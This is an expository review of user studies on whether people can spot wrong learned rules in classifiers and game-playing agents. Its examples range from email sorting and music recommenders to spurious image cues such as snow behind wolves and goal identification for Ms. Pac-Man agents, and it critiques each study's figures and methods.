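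| Version | Priority of this message, from 0 to 1 | Found the error | Missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.14 | 9 | 15 |
| Distance | 0.58 | 11 | 14 |
| Relevance | 1.00 | 19 | 4 |

The counts add up to 72, which is hard to reconcile with 48 participants who each saw a given set of messages once. The result also concerns only one message, and Groce and colleagues acknowledge that confident errors were too rare in the user study for a statistical test. They suggest combining the methods.

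Even a combination might not expose the rule about Bob. The distance version would rank his project message highly if its vocabulary were new, but not if it closely resembled his earlier messages. The relevance version might treat "Bob" as an informative word and lower the message's priority. FlashProg searches for cases on which two candidate rules disagree. A similar tool for email would need a rival rule, such as "hockey means sports", and could then prompt the user about messages that mention Bob but not hockey.

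### Measuring what users think the system does

The engineer needs a reasonable mental model to suspect that Bob's name is the problem. A mental model is a person's picture of how the system decides, which they use to predict what it will do. *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) measured the mental models of 62 people who used an internet radio service called AuPair for five days. Only one of them had any background in computer science. Participants started a station by naming an artist, then steered it by rating songs or adding guidelines such as "strongly prefer garage rock artists".

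Everyone received a 15-minute introduction to the controls. Half the participants had another 15 minutes on how AuPair worked, including how it measured the similarity of artists and where it got the words describing their music. Before and after the five days, all participants answered six multiple-choice questions about the best way to get a certain result, such as more music by artists similar to the Beatles. For each question, they also indicated how many of the four answers they could rule out. The score was

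score = Σ correctness × confidence,

where correctness is +1 or −1 and confidence runs from 1 to 4. The total can range from −24 to +24. Someone who is right four times with a confidence of 2 and wrong twice with a confidence of 4 scores zero, so this measure penalises confident mistakes heavily.

The people who had the extra instruction scored significantly higher on both occasions. Neither group's average score changed significantly during the five days, so using AuPair alone did not teach people how it worked. But the people without the instruction became more confident that they understood it, so their calibration got worse. Their average rating of their own understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, close to the other group's 5.3.

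Better understanding did not clearly lead to better results. Neither the extra instruction nor the final score predicted how satisfied people were with their playlists. Those whose scores improved most tended to be more satisfied, but the relationship explained only about 6% of the differences in satisfaction and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

AuPair also had music by only about 5,300 artists, so a listener who heard an unsuitable song could not easily tell whether AuPair had learned the wrong rule or had nothing better to play.

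### Complete and accurate explanations

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, used printed explanations instead of having a person teach the participants, as in the radio study. Seventeen people without a computer science background listened to up to eight songs from another recommender and said why they thought it had chosen each one.

This recommender picked artists by finding 15 people with similar taste among 200,000 listeners. To pick songs, it combined 100 decision trees, each a branching series of tests on features such as loudness and tempo. The most accurate explanations showed a sample of these trees, others replaced them with one simpler tree, and the least accurate reduced everything to a single feature. The explanations also varied in completeness, and the most complete included a diagram of the whole process and all 15 similar listeners.

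The researchers scored each mental model by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10. People who received highly accurate and complete explanations had three of the four best scores, with a maximum of 8.4. Those who received accurate but incomplete explanations had some of the worst. They focused much of their attention on the complicated trees and often didn't understand how the recommender chose artists. Each group had only four or five people, so these results are tentative.

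Every participant at some point assumed that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though a sheet in front of them listed everything it did use. One participant had read the sheet several times and still asked whether the computer considered the lyrics. Users who add plausible reasons of their own may believe that the system is following the intended rule when it is following a much cruder one.

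Simplified explanations can also cause the opposite mistake, leading users to suspect a fault that the system doesn't have. One participant who saw only the single-feature version could not understand why loudness kept coming up. The participant could reasonably have suspected a fault in the recommender, but the recommender used several features and the explanation showed only one. Participants shown this version gave the three lowest trust ratings. They rated their explanations as incomplete as well as inaccurate, although these were among the most complete.

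Most explanations also included the recommender's confidence in each song, but only two participants mentioned it, once each. People may therefore need a tool like WYSIWYT/ML to draw their attention to uncertain predictions, even when the confidence figures are already displayed.

### EluciDebug: changing the weight of a word

Understanding a wrong rule doesn't help users much if they can only correct it by providing more examples. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2011) point out in *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* that collecting enough examples can take an unrealistic amount of time and may not fix the errors that matter most to the user. In the WYSIWYT/ML study, labelling about 55 messages raised the classifier's accuracy by only 3%.

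EluciDebug lets people edit the learned rule directly. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, designed this prototype to look like an email program that sorts messages into two folders, hockey and baseball. Its classifier uses a method called naive Bayes, which treats every word as separate evidence:

P(topic | message) ∝ P(topic) × Π P(word | topic).

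P(topic) is the topic's share of the training messages, and the product covers the words in the message that the classifier uses. To estimate P(word | topic), the classifier divides the word's count in that topic by the total count of the words it uses. It first adds a small number, normally 1, to every word's count, so that a word absent from a topic's training messages does not get a probability of zero. The user changes a word's weight by changing this added number.

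Suppose the classifier uses ten words, and these occur a total of 90 times in each folder. "Stanley", as in hockey's Stanley Cup, occurs three times in the hockey folder and never in the baseball folder. Its probability is then (3 + 1)/(90 + 10) = 4% for hockey and (0 + 1)/(90 + 10) = 1% for baseball. If the folders are the same size and "Stanley" is the only one of the ten words in a message, the probability that the message is about hockey is 4/(4 + 1) = 80%.

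The user now makes the word more important by dragging up its hockey bar on a chart. If this raises the added number from 1 to 9, the word's probability under hockey becomes (3 + 9)/(90 + 18) ≈ 11%, and the probability that the message is about hockey rises to roughly 92%.

The chart shows all the words the classifier uses, with a bar for each topic. Users can add words, remove them, or adjust their bars. For each message, EluciDebug also shows which words influenced the prediction and how strongly. After every change, it marks the messages whose predicted topic has switched, and users can undo any change to the words. With this kind of chart, the engineer could notice a tall "sports" bar for "Bob" and lower it before the program misfiled anything.

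### What the EluciDebug study measured

The 77 participants had at most taken an introductory programming course. Forty used the full version of EluciDebug, and 37 used a version that showed no explanations and accepted only labels. The classifier started with five labelled messages per topic, and participants had 30 minutes to make its predictions as accurate as possible.

The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of messages assigned to a topic that belong there) and recall (the share of the topic's messages that the classifier finds). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a perfect classifier scores 1.

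| Measure | Full version | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the classifier, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| – obvious words, out of 8 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| – words with no obvious link to the topic, out of 8 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| – effect of folder size, out of 8 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| F1 score with the selected words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 score with every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |

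To test understanding, the researchers showed participants three training messages about swimming or tennis and asked how a classifier would sort 12 new ones, and why. The full version's advantage came mainly from words that happened to appear in its training messages but had no obvious link to the topic. Wrong rules often depend on such accidental cues, so this result is encouraging. However, the people who had used the full version could see a word chart during the test. They could apply what it showed, but the test does not establish that they would notice a misleading word unprompted.

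Users may also fail to understand what a system shows them. EluciDebug showed the effect of folder size with every prediction, but most people in both groups failed every question about that effect.

The accuracy results depend on which words the classifier can use. The full version did better when the software limited the labels-only group's classifier to ten words. When that classifier could use nearly all the words in its training messages, as text classifiers often do, the labels-only group did better because it had provided almost four times as many labels. It never did better when the groups were compared after the same number of actions. Explanations therefore helped people improve a classifier with less work, but labelling many messages produced the most accurate one.

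The F1 score also came from the same collection of hockey and baseball messages, so a classifier that recognised hockey by the names of that season's players could score well but do much worse on messages written a few years later.

### How users went about debugging

People with the full version of EluciDebug largely rewrote the learned rule. On average, they added 34.5 words, removed 8.2 and adjusted weights 18.3 times. The words they removed included 7.4 of the ten the software initially chose. This is the best evidence in these studies that end users will inspect a learned rule and reject parts of it. However, Kulesza and colleagues did not report whether the removed words were misleading or people simply preferred their own.

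Three of the people who could edit words never labelled a message, whereas everyone in the labels-only group labelled at least 56. Editing words may have distracted some people from labelling, which was simple and also worked. The labels-only group viewed about twice as many messages, and several of its members asked for the kind of information that the other group had.

Users of WYSIWYT/ML were cautious at first about the verdicts it copied, and most reviewed them. They could mark a prediction as "maybe wrong", but people interviewed in the pilot used this mark as a reminder to come back once they knew the topics better. Of these marks, 43% were on errors, compared with 77% of the firm rejections. A system that treats every mark as a correction could therefore learn from doubts that the user never meant as feedback.

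One participant in the study of printed explanations kept going back to the sheets for earlier songs to see which features recurred. Comparing sheets is a sensible way to look for a rule, because a single explanation cannot show whether a feature matters in general or only for that song.

### Checking a language model's judgements

A language model that classifies or grades material has no short list of word weights for users to edit, so users mostly have to judge its answers. *EduPanel* (2026) tested how well experts could do this with a system that uses three language-model agents to evaluate teaching videos. The researchers planted errors in its output and asked the experts how much they agreed with each result. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct results. They were better at catching false reports of a problem or feature (51%) than omissions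 (40%).

These experts knew the subject but had not taught the system, so their position differed from that of an end user correcting her own classifier. The planted errors also may not have followed from a single wrong rule. Still, objections can be hard to interpret. If 10% of a system's results were wrong and people performed at these rates, they would object correctly to 4.4% of all results and incorrectly to 9%, so only about a third of their objections would point to a real error.

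The experts had also rated the videos themselves, and they kept most of their ratings after seeing the system's output. They changed 21% of their ratings when the output contained a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Their own ratings gave them some protection against errors they had missed. An end user who lets a classifier file her email unseen lacks this protection because she hasn't judged the messages herself.

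## Image classifiers that rely on an unintended cue

EluciDebug users could read the words behind a prediction, but an image classifier works from pixels. If it has learned a wrong rule, that rule may depend on a cue nobody intended, such as the background. Researchers call this a shortcut or a spurious correlation. Experiments with such classifiers test whether an explanation reveals a cue that the user did not already suspect.

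These classifiers learned from labelled images, not demonstrations. In the three best-known experiments, most participants had some familiarity with machine learning, so the results are more likely to overstate end users' abilities than to understate them. Some other studies recruited lay people.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

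The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were right, but the classifier called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with explanations and answered both questions again.

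The explanations came from LIME, a method the paper introduced. LIME divides an image into patches, alters different combinations of them and records how the classifier's answer changes. It uses these results to estimate how much each patch contributed, then displays the most important ones.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
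| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The husky in snow and the wolf without snow were separating cases. Twelve students suspected the snow from the classifier's answers alone, though all 12 also suspected other cues. The other 15 missed it, and the explanations apparently helped most of them notice it. But no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and a second look may account for part of the change. The students also judged only a bad classifier, so the drop in trust does not show that they could tell it from a good one.

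In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) used huskies and wolves again, this time with a comparison group. People recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, studied a biased classifier's answers with or without explanations, then predicted its answers to other images. Three kinds of explanation significantly improved their predictions. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which reprints the study, people given uninformative explanations predicted less accurately than people given none.

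This is good evidence that explanations can teach people what a classifier does. However, a participant can learn to predict "wolf" for every snowy scene without concluding that the rule is wrong.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested people without machine-learning expertise, using text. One classifier sorted messages about Christianity and atheism partly by accidental details such as authors' names. It was right 94.0% of the time on familiar messages but only 57.3% on new web pages. A cleaned-up version scored 88.6% on the messages and 69.0% on the web pages. After seeing explanations, most participants correctly chose the cleaned-up version for real-world use. But they knew they had to choose between two classifiers, and an author's name looks out of place in a list of important words, whereas a highlighted patch of an image takes more interpretation.

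### A different background for every breed

For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to recognise ten dog breeds, each always shown against its own background. Beagles stood in a canyon, Great Pyrenees in snow and Yorkshire terriers in bamboo.

The 54 participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported experience with machine learning. They acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw four dogs at a time, each with the predicted breed and a heat map meant to show which pixels mattered. They rated whether the classifier was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

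The researchers compared three kinds of heat map. Gradient maps mark the pixels where a small change would most affect the classifier's score for a breed. SmoothGrad averages such maps over many slightly noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up the effects of the pixels as the image gradually emerges from a blank one. (People judging Ms. Pac-Man agents have seen heat maps too.)

| Heat map | Average rating of a normal classifier | Average rating of the background classifier |
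|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

The test images had the same backgrounds as the training images, so the background classifier presumably named the breeds correctly, and its answers would not have revealed the fault. With two of the three methods, participants still rated it much lower than the normal classifier. Most of them said the map did not highlight the part of the image they had expected. With Integrated Gradients, the third method, they rated the background classifier slightly higher than the normal one.

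Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants relied mainly on the predicted breeds rather than the heat maps. This conclusion fits the three other faulty classifiers better than the background classifier. One was trained on random labels, another had random values in its last layer, and the third was tested on breeds that were not in its training data. Participants firmly rejected all three because the predicted breeds were wrong. They were less sure about the background classifier, and some recommended it.

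The maps may therefore have helped more than the overall conclusion suggests. But nobody rated the background classifier without a map, so the odd backgrounds themselves may have made participants suspicious.

### Participants with and without a warning

The 2020 experiment did not control what participants already suspected. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made this the main comparison in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They randomly divided 200 people into two groups and explicitly warned only one group about possible unintended cues. About half had trained a machine learning model, while 52 had no familiarity with the field.

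To build a faulty classifier, the researchers added a cue to the training images of a single class. They then added the cue to images that the classifier had assigned to other classes. They counted the classifier as faulty if more than 85% of these images moved to the cue's class, and counted a classifier as normal only if fewer than 10% moved for every cue and class. Each altered image is a separating case, which the researchers could build because they knew the cue.

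Participants rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. Besides the predictions, they saw one of the following or nothing more:

- SmoothGrad heat maps.
- Concept scores, which estimate how strongly a class depends on a concept such as floppy ears. Somebody has to choose each concept and collect example images of it.
- The training images with the most influence on a prediction.

| Median rating | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
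|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw any of the explanations rated the faulty classifier 3, while those who saw only predictions rated it 4. Adebayo and colleagues report these results as statistically significant, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so participants doubted the classifier without rejecting it. The influential training images lowered the rating of the normal classifier just as much. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty classifier.

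A warning alone did not help. People who were warned but saw only predictions gave the faulty classifier a higher median rating than the normal one.

How these tools work helps explain the results. Suppose an engineer is checking a classifier that diagnoses arthritis from knee X-rays but relies on a hospital's tag in the image. If nobody has thought to include "hospital tag" among the concepts, it has no score, and Adebayo and colleagues found that the scores for the other concepts did not reveal the fault. A heat map can highlight the tag only if she picks an image that contains one and asks about the diagnosis the classifier links to it. Similarly, the influential training images help only if she starts from an X-ray with a tag and notices that the training images have tags too.

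Asking people whether they would recommend a classifier may also underestimate what they notice. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) found that participants considered a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

### Tags, stripes and blur

The hospital tag is a small, visible object. Adebayo and colleagues also used vertical stripes and a blurred background as cues. They compared how well heat maps revealed the cues by calculating how closely each map resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the cue. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 means a weak resemblance and anything above 0.75 means a strong one. This test involved no participants. The table gives the range across four heat-map methods.

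| Images | Tag, classifier relies on it | Tag, classifier ignores it | Blur, classifier relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.13–0.31 |
| Dogs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.29–0.35 |

The maps usually highlighted the tag but not the blur. The size of the difference is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same measure of blur on hand X-rays. Even with a perfect map, the user could not tell whether the classifier relies on the blur, the colour or the scenery, because the map would highlight the whole background.

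The maps also highlighted the tag when the classifier ignored it. On the dog images, they did so almost as strongly as when the classifier relied on it. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to investigate, but not proof that the classifier learned the wrong rule. A user could remove the tag and see whether the classifier's answer changes.

Adebayo and colleagues tested a method that finds concepts automatically, which could help users who don't already suspect a particular cue. The method cuts images into segments and treats these as possible concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

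*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for unknown cues. It proposes a different way to compare the explanations of faulty and normal classifiers. If the explanations differ, they contain information about the fault, but a person still has to notice and understand the difference.

### Contrasting images and explanations by concept

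Sixt and colleagues tested 240 people online, all with an academic degree, and kept 192 responses after quality checks. The task needed no expertise because the researchers had invented two block-shaped animals, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. The classifier had also learned to use the animals' colour and, to a lesser extent, the shape of their blocks. It was right 96.7% of the time. Its reliance on colour was hard to spot because changing the colour alone reversed its answer for only about 7% of images.

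One group saw contrasting images, in which software gradually altered an animal until the classifier gave the other answer. A second group saw automatically discovered concepts, shown as highlighted regions in example images. The third saw a plain grid of 50 images, arranged by the classifier's answer and certainty. Participants then judged whether each of five features was relevant to the classifier.

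| What participants saw | Correct overall | Correct about colour | Correct about the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting images | 84.5% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Plain grid | 80.8% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Automatically discovered concepts | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

Contrasting images were not significantly better than the grid overall, but they helped participants find the colour cue. They also caused false alarms, because the software slightly changed the background along with the relevant features and some participants took this as a sign that the background mattered. Participants who were shown concepts did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. They could not tell whether a highlighted animal meant that its colour, shape or posture mattered.

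Many participants expected a relevant feature to fit every image. One dismissed colour because there were blue animals of both kinds, and most people who reasoned this way missed the colour cue. Those who thought in terms of likelihood did better.

This is encouraging for contrasting images, but the questionnaire named colour as a possible cue, so participants had to judge that cue rather than think of one themselves. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining (2025)* gives participants even more help. Its instructions describe a classifier that mistakes snow for a sign of wolves, and the researchers added potentially misleading concepts to one of the lists that participants check. This kind of study can show whether people remove a bad cue when they are already looking for one.

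More recent work with lay participants gives little reason to overturn the 2022 result. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, asked 59 people from a university's participant pool to rate a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. To explain each decision, the researchers showed them five other images that the AI supposedly treated as similar. If all five shared the original's background, this meant the AI was using the background, which was irrelevant to the danger.

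An introductory video had warned participants that images that were too similar could mean the AI would fail on others. They still gave almost the same average rating whether the background stayed the same (55.0 out of 100) or varied (53.6). Only five of the 59 clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 clearly preferred identical ones. When the person's distance from the tracks varied across the images, which suggested that the AI was ignoring distance, participants rated the AI higher if the background stayed the same.

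In this study, the cue was clearly visible, but participants apparently failed to recognise it as a fault. Müller and Klausing suggest that people may instead have rated how relevant each feature was to the danger and disregarded the background. In either case, the explanation did not lead them to rate the AI lower. A real classifier would be harder to judge, because its similar images might share only sunny weather or a rural setting.

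Some newer tools are meant to show the cue in words or pictures. *DEXTER* (2025) generates images of the features that a classifier relies on. For the class "dog sled", none of the five most important features included a sled. In a user study, 100 Mechanical Turk workers judged how well such images matched the areas the classifier focused on, which is an easier task than discovering an unsuspected fault. *UNBOX* (2026) searches for descriptions that a classifier responds to strongly, using only its output probabilities. For example, if a classifier strongly associated "typing at a keyboard" with the class "space bar", the description should mention typing. A user who read it could then suspect that the classifier relies on typing, and test this with a photograph of a keyboard that nobody is using.

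## Ms. Pac-Man agents: identifying the goal from an explanation

Unlike an image classifier, which gives one answer per picture, an agent that plays a game makes hundreds of moves, and an observer can recognise its goal only from how those moves fit together. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could identify an agent's goal after seeing an explanation of its behaviour produced by explainable reinforcement learning (XRL). Participants were right 53% of the time with the best of four explanations and did no better than guessing with the worst.

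### Four agents and four explanations

In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the player steers a character through a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. Eating one of the maze's four energy pills turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the character can then eat them too. Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play the game, each with a different reward. Towers's thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (2025), covers the same experiment and describes how each agent should behave.

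| Goal | Reward | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot | Clears the maze and avoids ghosts |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each pill or blue ghost | Eats a pill, hunts the blue ghosts, then goes for the next pill |
| Survive | +0.5 for each time step alive | Keeps away from ghosts and uses pills for protection |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each time step alive | Runs into ghosts, but avoids blue ones because they cannot kill it |

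The researchers included the goal of losing a life, which no sensible player would pursue, to see whether people recognise irrational as well as rational behaviour.

They recruited 100 people online and did not select them for knowledge of AI, so most were probably end users. Each question showed a still from the game and an explanation of what one of the agents would do there. Participants chose the agent's goal from the four in the table. They answered four questions with each type of explanation:

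- **Video of a similar situation.** Software searches the agent's past play for a moment that resembles the still, then shows what the agent did next.
- **Predicted future rewards.** A chart shows the reward the agent expects at each of the next 40 time steps, and a language model summarises it in a sentence.
- **Next action.** A short text gives the agent's next move, such as "left".
- **Saliency map.** This is a heat map, like those for image classifiers, that highlights the parts of the still with the most influence on the next move.

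The reward chart requires a change to the agent. An ordinary agent of this kind estimates a single number for each possible move, the total reward it can expect afterwards:

Q = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …].

Here r₁ is the next reward, E is the expected value, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The total does not show when the rewards will come or how large each will be. But the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, so an agent can learn to estimate E[r₁], E[r₂] and so on separately. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method. In one example from the thesis, the summary shown to the user gives an expected reward of 0.78 in five time steps and another of 0.62 in eight.

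### Why one move reveals so little

| Explanation | Correct answers | People with at least three of four correct | Answers marked "confident" or "very confident" | Correct among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 44 of 100 | 68% | 57% |
| Predicted future rewards | 34.9% | 9 of 100 | 45% | 37% |
| Next action | 28.7% | 8 of 100 | 55% | 28% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 5 of 100 | 47% | 24% |
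| Guessing | 25% | 5 of 100 | – | – |

With the saliency map, 67 people got at least one of their four answers right, almost exactly the number expected from guessing (about 68).

A single move usually fits several goals. An agent may go left to eat a dot, reach a pill, escape from a ghost on the right or run into one on the left. A saliency map often leaves the goal unclear too, because it explains only one move. If it highlights a ghost, the agent could be hunting the ghost, fleeing from it or trying to get caught. A video shows many moves, so it is more likely to include one that rules out some of these goals. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) had pointed out in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that agents often take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so someone who studies them one at a time may never see the larger plan.

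Other research also suggests that people think about agents in terms of what comes next. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), participants who explained an agent's behaviour often mentioned its future actions. In *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (2021), most participants said that a summary of a whole run made the agent's goals easier to understand than an explanation of every step did.

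However, the evidence that showing the future helps comes mainly from the video. With the reward chart, participants recognised the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5% of the time, but averaged only about 30% on the other three goals. Towers and colleagues explain that only this agent had negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it.

In principle, participants could have used the chart to tell all four goals apart. According to the thesis, the dot-eating agent gets a reward every two or three time steps, and the agent that eats pills and ghosts gets one every 20 to 30. Over 40 steps, the first agent's chart should show between 13 and 20 peaks and the second's only one or two. The chart for survival should be a flat line above zero. The real charts were noisier, and to read them people had to know how the researchers had rewarded each goal. About half of the participants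 missed even the minus sign.

### Which goals people confused

Participants gave about 100 answers per agent for each explanation. With the video, they were most likely to recognise the agent that ate pills and ghosts (69.3%) and least likely to recognise the dot-eating agent (40.5%). They mistook the dot-eating agent for the one that ate pills and ghosts in 46 cases, slightly more often than they identified it correctly. Both agents move around the maze eating things, and a short video may not show what they do differently.

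In 45 cases, participants recognised the agent whose goal was to lose a life. In 28 cases they thought its goal was to eat pills and ghosts, and in 21 they thought it was to survive. Both mistakes are understandable, because the agent runs towards ghosts, which looks like hunting, and away from blue ghosts, which looks like caution. It actually avoids blue ghosts because they cannot kill it.

In the next-action answers, participants favored some goals over others. Each goal was correct in about 100 of the 400 questions, but participants chose "survive" 144 times, "eat dots" 111 times, "lose a life" 86 times and "eat pills and ghosts" 59 times. Towers and colleagues suspect people preferred to believe the agent was trying to survive or eat dots rather than die. That can explain only part of the pattern, because participants chose "eat pills and ghosts" even less often than "lose a life", although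 it is a sensible goal.

The preference also makes the next action look more informative than it was. Participants recognised the surviving agent 46.5% of the time with this explanation, but they also chose "survive" in about a third of the questions where that answer was wrong.

With the saliency map, the most popular answer was wrong for all four agents. For the agent whose goal was to lose a life, 37 answers were "eat dots". Towers and colleagues suggest that people and neural networks rely on different parts of the screen for the same goal. If so, a map can lead many people to the same wrong answer.

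Observers also attribute sensible aims to agents in other settings. For *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine people as they watched an agent learn to cross a frozen lake. One inference was that the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward did not include safety. In a second study, 34 people watched a cleaning robot and a robot that pushed medication towards a patient. Some thought the medication robot was trying to be accurate or to place the medication safely. But the researchers had told them each robot's objective and rewards beforehand, so this study does not test whether they would have noticed a wrong goal.

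This tendency could hide a wrong rule from a user, who may see odd behaviour as a clumsy attempt at the intended goal. But people can accept a strange goal when the evidence is clear. About half chose "lose a life" when the chart showed negative rewards.

### Confidence in wrong answers

Participants rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale. With the video, confidence somewhat predicted accuracy, which rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. The exception was the five "very unconfident" answers, four of which were right. Participants were still poorly calibrated, since two in five of their "very confident" answers were wrong.

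When the explanation was the agent's next action, only 10 of the 48 "very confident" answers (20.8%) were correct, while guessing would produce 12. In the three middle confidence categories, accuracy stayed between 28.6% and 29.7%. These results are weak evidence that accuracy fell as confidence rose, as Towers and colleagues describe. It is safer to conclude that confidence did not indicate whether an answer was right.

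People can fully understand an explanation and still not learn the goal from it. Participants rated the next action 3.50 out of 5 for helping them understand the goal, almost the same as the video's 3.56, but they identified the goal correctly about half as often with the next action as with the video. "The agent will move left" is easy to understand, which may have made the question seem easier than it was. The reward chart received the lowest rating, 3.01, but produced the second-highest accuracy.

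Gyevnar and Towers had already argued that such ratings measure people's opinions of an explanation rather than its practical value. A designer who chose among these four explanations by asking users which ones they understood would rank the next-action explanation far too high.

Towers and colleagues conclude that the explanations made people overestimate their ability to identify the agent's goal. The experiment cannot establish this, because nobody rated their confidence without an explanation. Some participants might have been just as confident after seeing only the still.

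### Naming a goal and noticing a wrong one

The lack of a group without explanations matters less for accuracy. The researchers paired each of the 20 stills with all four agents equally often, so the still gave no clue to the goal, and people who saw nothing else would have averaged 25%. A group that watched the agent play for a few minutes would have been a more useful comparison. The video comes close to this, and its success suggests that users should watch an agent before relying on a more elaborate explanation.

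The task was easier than an end user's in one respect, because the right goal was always on the list, even when it was as odd as losing a life. A user with no list would have to think of that goal herself.

In another respect, the participants' task was harder than a user's, because they had not taught the agent and had no intended goal to compare it with. A user only needs to notice that the agent is pursuing a different goal from the one she intended. Only 45 video answers correctly named the goal of the agent that was meant to lose a life, but only about six mistook it for the dot-eating agent. A user who had wanted a dot-eater and judged the videos in the same way would have rejected this agent about 94% of the time. If she had wanted an agent that ate pills and ghosts but got the dot-eater, she would have accepted it in 46% of cases. These figures are only a rough guide, because someone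 who expects a particular behaviour may be quicker to see it.

Towers and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched the reward used in training, which ignores the possibility of goal misgeneralisation. They acknowledge that the agents sometimes made moves that did not suit their goals. Some answers marked wrong may therefore have been reasonable descriptions of what an agent was doing.

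The survey itself may also partly explain the low accuracy. Several participants wrote that the task or the explanations confused them, and the survey had no attention checks after the opening questions. Half of the participants finished the instructions, all 16 goal questions and the ratings in about 14 minutes or less.

### Altered images and labelled rewards

Two earlier studies helped people more by showing what an agent responds to or which rewards it expects. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) used counterfactual images, which change a scene just enough to make the agent choose a different move. In one example, Pac-Man does not take the shortest path to a pill, but he takes that path when a nearby ghost is removed from the image. This suggests that the agent was avoiding the ghost.

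The researchers trained three agents that focused on blue ghosts, power pills (the same as energy pills) or staying away from ordinary ghosts. Participants saw five important moments from each agent's play and picked up to two objects that mattered most to its strategy. They got a point for an agent if they picked the right object and no wrong one. (Picking Pac-Man himself did not count against them.)

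| What participants saw | People | Average score, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original scenes only | 30 | 0.80 |
| Scenes with images from an older method | 28 | 1.18 |
| Scenes with images from the new method | 23 | 1.65 |

The new images helped significantly, even though they often misrepresented how the agent would act. When the researchers fed such images back to the three agents, they made the intended move only 46% to 59% of the time. The benefit may be somewhat smaller than the scores suggest, because the researchers could not screen every group for inattention in the same way. Each group started with 30 people, and the researchers removed anyone who never looked at the altered images, among other reasons, but they could not apply this check to the first group.

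Understanding the agents better did not help participants choose between them. For each pair of agents, they chose which should play for them to score more points and which to survive longer. The three groups did about equally well. The agent that avoided ghosts survived for 6,490 time steps on average and scored 944 points, while the one that hunted blue ghosts survived for 708 steps and scored 2,036. Huber and colleagues note that people often expect an agent that survives longer to score more. To choose correctly, a user has to understand both the game and the agent's goal.

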